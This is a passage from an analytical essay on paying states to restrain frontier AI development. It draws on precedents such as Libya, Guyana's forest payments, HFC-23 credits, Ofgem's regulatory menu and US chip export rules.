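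There is no good evidence that Libya deliberately exaggerated its programme to get better terms, and it handed over the equipment rather than cheating after the deal. But in 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. What happens to a government after such a deal may therefore make others less willing to accept one.

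### Forests and waste gases

Norway agreed in 2009 to pay Guyana up to $250 million for limiting deforestation. The amount depended on how far deforestation stayed below a reference level. Guyana had been losing only about 0.03% of its forest a year, but the two governments later set the reference level at 0.275%, roughly halfway between Guyana's past rate and the average for developing countries. Most of the restraint that Norway counted was therefore predictable from Guyana's past record. To limit this problem, the agreement reduced payments if deforestation rose well above its past level.

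Norway knew how quickly Guyana had cleared forest in the past but not how much it would clear without a deal, and Guyana's government argued that clearing much more would be profitable. Roopsind and colleagues later compared Guyana with a weighted combination of similar countries and estimated that tree cover loss from 2010 to 2015 was about 35% lower than it would have been without the deal. Loss rose again after the payments ended. Payments can therefore reduce forest loss even when the baseline is generous, although a generous baseline makes each tonne of carbon saved more expensive.

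The trade in credits for destroying HFC-23 went worse. This powerful greenhouse gas is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and under a United Nations scheme, factories in developing countries could destroy it and sell the resulting credits to rich countries. The credits sold for far more than it cost to destroy the gas. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider found that some plants produced more of the gas when it could earn them credits than when it could not. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

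Buyers overpaid mostly because they paid every supplier the same market price, whatever its costs. The extra waste was a hidden-action problem, because buyers wanted less of the gas to exist but paid factories according to how much they destroyed.

An experiment by Kelsey Jack in Malawi gives cleaner evidence that people's choices can reveal their costs. She allocated some tree-planting contracts to landholders by auction and others by lottery. Those who won contracts in the auction kept significantly more trees alive over three years than those who got them by lottery. Most of the low bidders seem to have bid low because their costs of looking after trees were low, rather than because they planned to neglect them.

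### A regulator that published its menu

Ofgem regulates the companies that own Britain's gas and electricity networks. They are local monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much spending they may recover from customers. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its costs when Ofgem sets the allowance.

Ofgem (2004) proposed a sliding scale for companies with poorly justified forecasts. They could spend more than they had justified, but would earn less if they then underspent. The proposal grew into a menu called the Information Quality Incentive. *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, sets out the terms Ofgem used for electricity distribution in 2014.

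Ofgem estimated each company's efficient costs and compared the estimate with the company's forecast. It set the allowance at an average of the two, with three quarters of the weight on its own estimate. The higher the forecast was relative to Ofgem's estimate, the smaller the share of any saving the company could keep. An upfront payment also rewarded low forecasts and penalised high ones.

If Ofgem's estimate was £100 million and the company agreed, the company had an allowance of £100 million, kept 60% of any saving and received £1.7 million upfront. If it forecast £120 million instead, it had an allowance of £105 million, kept 50% of any saving and paid £1.8 million upfront. In both cases, it bore the same percentage of any overspending as it kept of any saving. The table shows what a company would gain or lose in total, in millions of pounds.

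| What the company spends | It forecasts 90 | It forecasts 100 | It forecasts 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 7.95 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.3 |

In every row, a company does best by forecasting what it will spend. Without the upfront payment, a company that expected to spend 100 would gain most by forecasting 130, the highest figure considered. As in the theory, low-cost companies earn a rent, and they accept terms that let them keep more of their savings and make them bear more of their overruns.

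The company with costs of 120 loses money whatever it reports. Ofgem could impose such a loss because a network company can appeal against its settlement but can't easily abandon its network, whereas a state could refuse to sign.

### What the companies chose, and why Ofgem gave up the menu

Ofgem had accepted the plans of four electricity companies, all in one group, at an early stage, and the four received a bonus of 2.5% of their spending. The five remaining groups forecast spending 3.8% to 13.4% above Ofgem's final estimates. The menu gave them different terms based on those forecasts, so on paper it had separated them.

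UK Power Networks submitted the highest forecast. It would lose about £345 million if it spent that much, and gain about £75 million if it spent only what Ofgem thought necessary. That gain is 1.2% of Ofgem's figure, whereas an accurate forecast would have earned 1.7% for the same spending. So a company that could run its network for Ofgem's figure gave up only 0.5% of that figure by overstating its costs by more than 13%.

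Ofgem (2018) concluded that the menu had not been fully effective, because over several rounds of regulation companies had systematically forecast more than they later spent. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reports gaps of 1% to 23%, depending on the sector and the group of companies. It also shows that an honest forecast could earn a company little extra. Under the terms for gas distribution, a company that spent £85 million would receive £12.4 million if it had forecast £85 million and £12.1 million if it had forecast £105 million.

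Underspending does not prove that the forecasts were dishonest, because the menu also paid companies to cut costs, so some should have spent less than they honestly expected. Nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the menu, and they blamed the gaps on specific circumstances that Ofgem had overlooked. Ofgem accepted that some of the difference could reflect real efficiency.

A more basic weakness was that the companies could influence the estimate Ofgem judged them against. Under the menu, companies do best by reporting honestly only if that estimate stays fixed, but Ofgem based it partly on their own submissions. When the electricity companies cut their requests by £743 million in a second round, Ofgem's estimate of efficient spending fell by £625 million, according to their joint submission in the British Gas case.

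A company loses its incentive to forecast accurately if its forecast can shift Ofgem's estimate even slightly. A company that expects to spend 100 loses 0.2 by forecasting 110 if Ofgem's estimate stays at 100, but ends up about 0.4 ahead if the higher forecast raises the estimate to 101. It may also expect a low forecast today to lower its allowance at the next review, which is called the ratchet effect.

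Ofgem considered a stronger menu that would have increased the difference in the gas example from £0.3 million to £2 million. But companies that differed only slightly from Ofgem's estimate might then have faced severe penalties, even when the estimate was wrong.

Ofgem also changed the terms after companies had chosen. It had said that a company matching its estimate would earn no extra reward. After the plans came in, Ofgem found further savings it thought companies should make, and no remaining company would have earned anything upfront. It therefore made the menu more generous, at a cost to customers of about £290 million. British Gas, whose bills include network charges, appealed, arguing that a reward announced after companies had submitted their plans could not have improved them. The competition authority partly agreed, and Oxera's *Electricity distribution* reports that the authority's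 decision cut the companies' revenue by around £105 million.

The trade magazine Utility Week reported that Ofgem planned to drop both the menu and early acceptance from its next set of controls. For electricity distribution, the consultancy Oxera (2020) describes a replacement that combines rewards for good business plans with sharing rates that depend on how confident Ofgem is in the forecast costs. A company can keep more of its savings where Ofgem has good independent evidence. Oxera (2021) puts the new rates at 15% to 50%, compared with 53% to 58% for most companies before.

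Ofgem therefore moved from letting companies sort themselves towards checking their claims. It still cuts what they ask for, and allowed 85% of requested baseline spending in its December 2025 decisions on three other network sectors, according to Oxera (2025).

### How close these cases come to frontier AI

North Korea is the closest precedent for the information an AI coalition would lack, because its hostile government concealed its past work, its intentions and a second programme at another site. But North Korea was poor and badly needed fuel, and its main reactor was a single building that inspectors could watch. A state at the AI frontier would probably be rich, and it could spread its training across many data centres.

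A more basic difference is that Ukraine no longer had a missile once it left the country, whereas a government that hands over an AI model can keep a copy, and its engineers still know how to train another. AI restraint is therefore more like Volpe's mature nuclear programmes, where the difficulty is promising not to restart. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the first enrichment plant. If the equivalent is a first competitive frontier model, the United States and China have long passed the stage at which Volpe thinks buying out a programme works best. His advice would apply more naturally to countries now deciding whether to build such a model.

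Libya resembles a country whose AI programme depends on imported chips. Outsiders could watch Libya's purchases and offer it sanctions relief, which it valued. If a country made its own chips, outsiders would see less of its programme and have less to offer.

Guyana's deal resembles paying a state with weak AI capabilities not to attempt what it was unlikely to do anyway. But satellites can measure forest loss every year, and halving deforestation brings roughly half the climate benefit of ending it, whereas halving the number of frontier training runs might leave most of the danger in place.

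Of the cases here, the British menu is closest to the menus of contract theory, and Ofgem used it in easier conditions than a coalition would face. Ofgem could audit what companies spent and compare 14 electricity distribution companies, and an outside authority could overrule it. It still ruled out early acceptance in gas and electricity transmission, partly because too few owners were competing. Gas transmission had only one company, and a single owner held over 70% of electricity transmission by value. The market for frontier AI restraint would be about as concentrated.

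## Could such menus be written and kept for frontier AI?

The theory of menus assumes several things that a real coalition would have to arrange. The payer's ability to keep its word matters more than some of the others, which are less important than they seem.

### Odds that nobody can check

The best menu depends on how likely a state is to be weak. With no past deals to learn from, two analysts with the same satellite pictures could reasonably disagree, one putting the chance at 1/4 and the other at 2/3.

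In the running example, this disagreement reduces the offering side's gain only slightly. The menu of 8 units of restraint for 24 or 4 units for 16 is best when there is an even chance that a state is weak. If the chance is actually 1/4, the offering side gains 18 from this menu, compared with 18.7 from the menu designed for those odds. If the chance is 2/3, it gains 21.3 instead of 22. States choose a package by comparing it with their own costs, so the menu separates the types however wrong the assumed odds are.

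Assuming that capable states are too rare to include would be a bigger mistake. If the odds are in fact even, leaving them out lowers the expected gain from 20 to 16 and loses the restraint that matters most.

Mistakes about costs do more damage than mistakes about odds. If restraint costs a capable state 4.5 per unit but the offering side thinks it costs 4, the state will turn down 16 for 4 units, because they would cost it 18, and the offering side's expected gain falls from 20 to 12. The offering side could insure against this by paying 18 for the smaller package and 26 for the larger one. It would then expect to gain 18 whether the true cost is 4 or 4.5, which is worth doing if the chance of the higher cost is more than one in four. For frontier AI, the chance of a mistake that size is surely higher than that, because a government's costs include whatever its leaders hope to gain from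 the technology. A sensible coalition would therefore offer more than the textbook menu.

### Would two options be enough?

A coalition that knows so little could not calculate a finely graded schedule of payments, and diplomats probably could not negotiate one. But a crude menu can capture most of the gain from the optimal one. William Rogerson showed this in 2003 for government procurement, using a menu of just two contracts.

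The same is true in the version of the running example where costs are spread evenly between 2 and 4 per unit. The offering side gains 18 from a single package for everyone and 18.67 from the best possible tariff. If it instead offers a choice between 7 units for 26 and 5 units for 20, it gains 18.5, which is three quarters of the best tariff's improvement over the single package. States with costs below 3 take the larger package, and the rest take the smaller one.

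Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, designed a two-option menu for a climate treaty. Each country privately knows the cost of cutting its emissions and keeps part of the benefit of any cut. A country can pay a fixed sum into a green fund and carry on as before. Or it can pay a larger sum and receive a subsidy for each unit of effort to cut emissions, equal to the benefit that effort brings to the rest of the world. The payments cover the subsidies, so the treaty needs no outside money.

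Martimort and Sand-Zantman tested the simple menu on countries whose efficiency at cutting emissions varies by a factor of two. They report that when 65% of the benefit stays within the country, the least efficient 30% of countries choose the flat payment, and the menu loses 10.7% of the best treaty's welfare. When 85% stays within the country, the least efficient 70% choose the flat payment, and the loss is less than 2%.

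The welfare totals behind those percentages can't be right. The totals given for the best treaty are 0.367 and 0.380, but in the same model world welfare is about 0.66 and 0.73 with no treaty. Recalculating the example from the model's equations shows that the simple menu achieves about 84% of the best treaty's improvement over no treaty in the first case and 78% in the second. That is still most of the gain, so the main point holds.

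The menu would suit AI badly. The countries that pay the flat sum and carry on are the ones that find restraint most expensive, and with AI these would be the capable states. The treaty would collect a fee from the leading programmes, let them continue, and spend the money on restraint elsewhere. Martimort and Sand-Zantman find that adding one large, reluctant country does not change which options the other countries choose. This is reassuring for the climate, but an AI coalition would mainly be trying to change what that country does. An AI menu could be just as simple, but both options would have to require some restraint.

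The companion paper, *Solving the Global Warming Problem* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2012), also explains why a market in emission rights might not attract enough members. If every country starts with the same rights, those with high costs of cutting emissions have to buy more and may prefer to stay out. A market in rights to train frontier models would have the same trouble attracting the states that most wanted to train them.

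Another advantage of crude menus is that they reveal less. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models rivals who can cut corners on safety to go faster. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, but those who learn that they are close may race harder. In this model, making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. The later journal version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reports the same two opposing effects. A state's choice from a two-option menu would show only which side of a dividing line it was on. But if the two packages differed greatly and few states were at the frontier, that might be enough to start the race the offer was meant to prevent.

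### Who decides for a state?

The screening models treat a state as a single actor with one piece of private information. In practice, companies hold most of the chips and AI models, and they can act without their government or against its wishes.

Companies have also been able to get computing power without owning any chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A government could therefore have accepted payment for restraint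 at home while its companies kept training models abroad.

The best reply is that a government's difficulty in controlling its companies is part of its type. Martimort and Sand-Zantman count political costs along with technical ones, so a government with powerful AI companies would be a high-cost supplier of restraint and would choose its package accordingly. The menu still works as long as the government knows its own costs.

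A government may not know what its own companies' best models can do. A company that holds back its best model from the public can also hold it back from ministers, especially if it expects them to sell its programme to a foreign coalition. The government would then face the same problem with its companies that the coalition faces with the government, and would need some way to get honest answers from them. Martimort and Sand-Zantman leave this two-level problem for later research.

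Companies could also be parties to the deal. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Companies would join because members could charge governments more, keep access to lucrative markets and get public help with the cost of complying. The cartel would enforce standards that make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, which is a much smaller request than giving up frontier training. A company whose whole value depends on having the best model would want far more than a premium on government contracts before giving that up.

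The government making the offer isn't a single actor either. In November 2026, BIS tightened its chip rules and announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). A foreign government deciding whether to trust an American offer would have to work out which part of the US government was making it and whether the others agreed.

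### Benefits in the right amounts

A menu needs a benefit that can be offered in different amounts, which rules out a security pact. Chips would work as well as money, since US export rules already count them by total processing performance, which adds up the computing power of different chip models.

The risk that chips will end up strengthening the restricted programme is hard to remove. Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply intertwined and often identical in function. A benefit useful enough to persuade a capable state would therefore probably be useful for frontier work too. Vaynman and Volpe suggest watermarks or distinct hardware to tell the uses apart, but the coalition would need such hardware ready before making its offer.

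Renting out computing power looks safer, because the coalition could keep the chips on its own territory, supply each state with the amount in its package, and cut off any state that misused them. But the easier a benefit is to take back, the more the recipient has to trust the payer. A state that had closed its own data centres and relied on rented ones could lose its computing power whenever the coalition chose.

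### A bill that grows by itself

Even if a coalition could design a fair set of payments today, it might not be able to afford next year's. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, starts from the fact that an AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, because chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. In the study's model, each actor compares a capability's value to it with the cost of acquiring it, so the number of actors that want the capability grows steadily as the cost falls.

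Sytsma is concerned with controls on dangerous capabilities, but the same comparison determines which states would have to be paid. As a made-up example, suppose ten states value a capability at 10, 20, and so on up to 100. Reproducing it costs 80 at first, and the cost halves every year. A state's reservation value is what the capability is worth to it minus that cost. The table shows, for each year, the cost of a deal that buys out every interested state, first if the offering side knew each state's value and then if it had to offer all ten the same price.

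| Year of the deal | Cost of reproducing the capability | States that want it | Bill if values are known | Bill at one price for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 2 | 30 | 200 |
| Second | 40 | 6 | 210 | 600 |
| Third | 20 | 8 | 360 | 800 |
| Fourth | 10 | 9 | 450 | 900 |

Four new states qualify in the second year, two in the third and one in the fourth. By the fourth year, there are 4.5 times as many interested states as in the first, but the bill with known values is 15 times as large, because the early states also gain more from refusing as the capability gets cheaper. Hidden values increase the bill by the largest proportion in the first year, when eight of the ten states collect 20 each for giving up something they don't yet want.

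These figures assume that a capability keeps its value as it ages. That assumption holds for a deal meant to keep a particular danger out of circulation, such as the ability to design a new pathogen. A deal covering only the current frontier would grow more slowly, because a state that wants an economic or military lead would pay less for a model that everyone else already has.

Export controls help by keeping acquisition costs up. In the example, holding the cost at 40 for another year would save 150 in the third year if values were known. Sytsma expects such controls to delay acquisition for a limited time rather than contain it permanently, and suggests using the delay to protect the other things someone would need to turn an AI capability into harm. Sytsma also recommends investing in enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. The cost of paying each actor rises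 quickly as their number grows, so payments look most useful early and for a few states.

A coalition would also have to divide the bill among its members. In Martimort and Sand-Zantman's model, if the other countries would carry on with the treaty after one refused to join, every country would rather stay out and avoid its contribution, and no treaty could improve on having none. Their menu works because a single refusal ends the agreement. A coalition that feared an AI race would find it hard to make that threat, since its members would presumably rather cover a missing contribution than let the deal collapse.

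### Why a leader might stop paying

Suppose a leading state pays a laggard 10 a year to suspend its frontier programme. The laggard starts one year behind and falls another six months behind for each year of suspension. Once it is two years behind, it has no realistic chance of catching up. Until then, resuming the programme would be worth 25 to it.

By the start of the third year, the laggard is two years behind and can no longer credibly threaten to race, so the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this. At the start of the second year, it can take one last payment of 10 or return to the race, which is worth 25 to it, so it chooses to race. The deal therefore lasts only a year, even if both sides would have been better off continuing it.

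Paying everything in advance would only shift the risk to the payer, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Depositing the money with a neutral bank, as in the renewal example, would help if no government could pressure the bank. Such a bank might be hard to find for the United States and China, the two states most likely to be at the frontier.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse this problem and propose a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Those discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. In the example, if the leader's help kept the gap at one year, the laggard's threat to resume racing would be as strong in the tenth year as in the first, and the leader would still have a reason to share.

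Paying in technology binds the payer because it strengthens the recipient, which is the usual objection to paying this way. Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain does not require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

If being ahead is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only when the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very far behind presumably has no threat to preserve. When the gap is very small, each side has a good chance of winning, and sharing could hand victory to the other.

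For AI, it is also unclear which discoveries the leader should share. The nuclear version has a fairly natural dividing line, since a country can run a power station without building a bomb. If civilian and military AI are as hard to separate as Vaynman and Volpe think, the leader would struggle to find technology that preserved the laggard's threat without also advancing the work it had promised to stop. Medical models or better safety methods might be acceptable to share, but they might not keep a laggard competitive.

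Technology sharing also protects some types of state better than others. A capable state can harm the leader's position by breaking off a deal, so it has some leverage over the payer. A weak state has almost none, and in the running example the weak state must be paid more than its costs. The coalition could reassure it by paying in small instalments as it supplies restraint, so that neither side is ever owed much. Sharing technology with a weak state would also reassure it, but might make it a capable state that demands a higher price at the next renewal.

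The threat of a renewed race can sometimes sustain restraint without any payment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rival firms share a risk of disaster whenever the leader gets too far ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing forever is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium. Under pacing, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe and waits. When the two are level and not too far beyond the safe point, both pause.

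The model is about companies, though its authors think it may also apply to the United States and China. It makes the payer's promise look less fragile when leaders are frightened enough to want to stop for their own sake. But it offers little help to someone trying to pay a laggard to stay behind, because the laggard's catching up is part of what makes both sides stop.

### Chip exports, the nearest thing to a tiered offer

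The United States came close to publishing a menu for chips in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 2025). Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could import advanced chips in unlimited quantities. About 120 other countries could import them up to a cap. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips.

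Countries and companies in the middle group had some choice. The White House said that a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with America's. Companies could apply for approved status if they accepted requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an approved company got its own allocation, and its chips no longer counted against the cap of the country where it built.

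This part does resemble screening. Strict security costs an honest operator some money, but it could ruin the business of one that planned to pass chips on to China. Operators with nothing to hide would be more likely to apply, so Washington would have learned something about operators' intentions, which it couldn't easily see, from whether they applied. Giving companies their own allocations also avoided treating each country as a single decision-maker.

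The rest of the rule was not a menu, because the US government assigned each country to a group, and a country in the middle group could not move to the top one by accepting tougher terms. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule as dictating who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could go and how importers had to protect them. The US government therefore did most of the sorting, using alliances and rivalries that anyone could observe, and states sorted themselves only to a small extent.

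The rule also did not require countries to promise restraint. A cap limits what a state can build with American chips, but a government could accept it and still run the most ambitious programme it could manage. The United States was offering access in return for security, which differs from paying a state to stop its frontier programme.

We don't know how countries would have chosen, because the Trump administration told its officials in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, not to enforce the rule. It also promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). American companies and several partner governments had protested against the rule.

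The replacement took a year and a half. A rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 formally abolished most of the old framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

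Exporters in any country also need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, combined across linked data centres. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

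There is even less of a menu here than in 2025. Treatment depends on where a country is on Washington's list and where a company has its headquarters, and a government can't change either by making a commitment. Data centre operators, however, can choose between giving up large Chinese customers and applying for a licence to keep them. That choice may reveal how much the Chinese business is worth to an operator, but it reveals little about any state's AI programme.

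The history is more useful as evidence about the payer. BIS presented the 2025 framework, which lasted four months, as a three-year roadmap that would give industry some predictability, but it declined to fix allocations for later years because circumstances might change. A government that had tightened its security early to earn a larger allocation would have seen its neighbours escape the cap without doing anything. If it was one of the five countries named in November 2026, it would then have needed licences again. A state can buy chips from someone else or smuggle them in, but a state that had closed its frontier programme in exchange for an allocation would have had to rebuild the programme from further behind.
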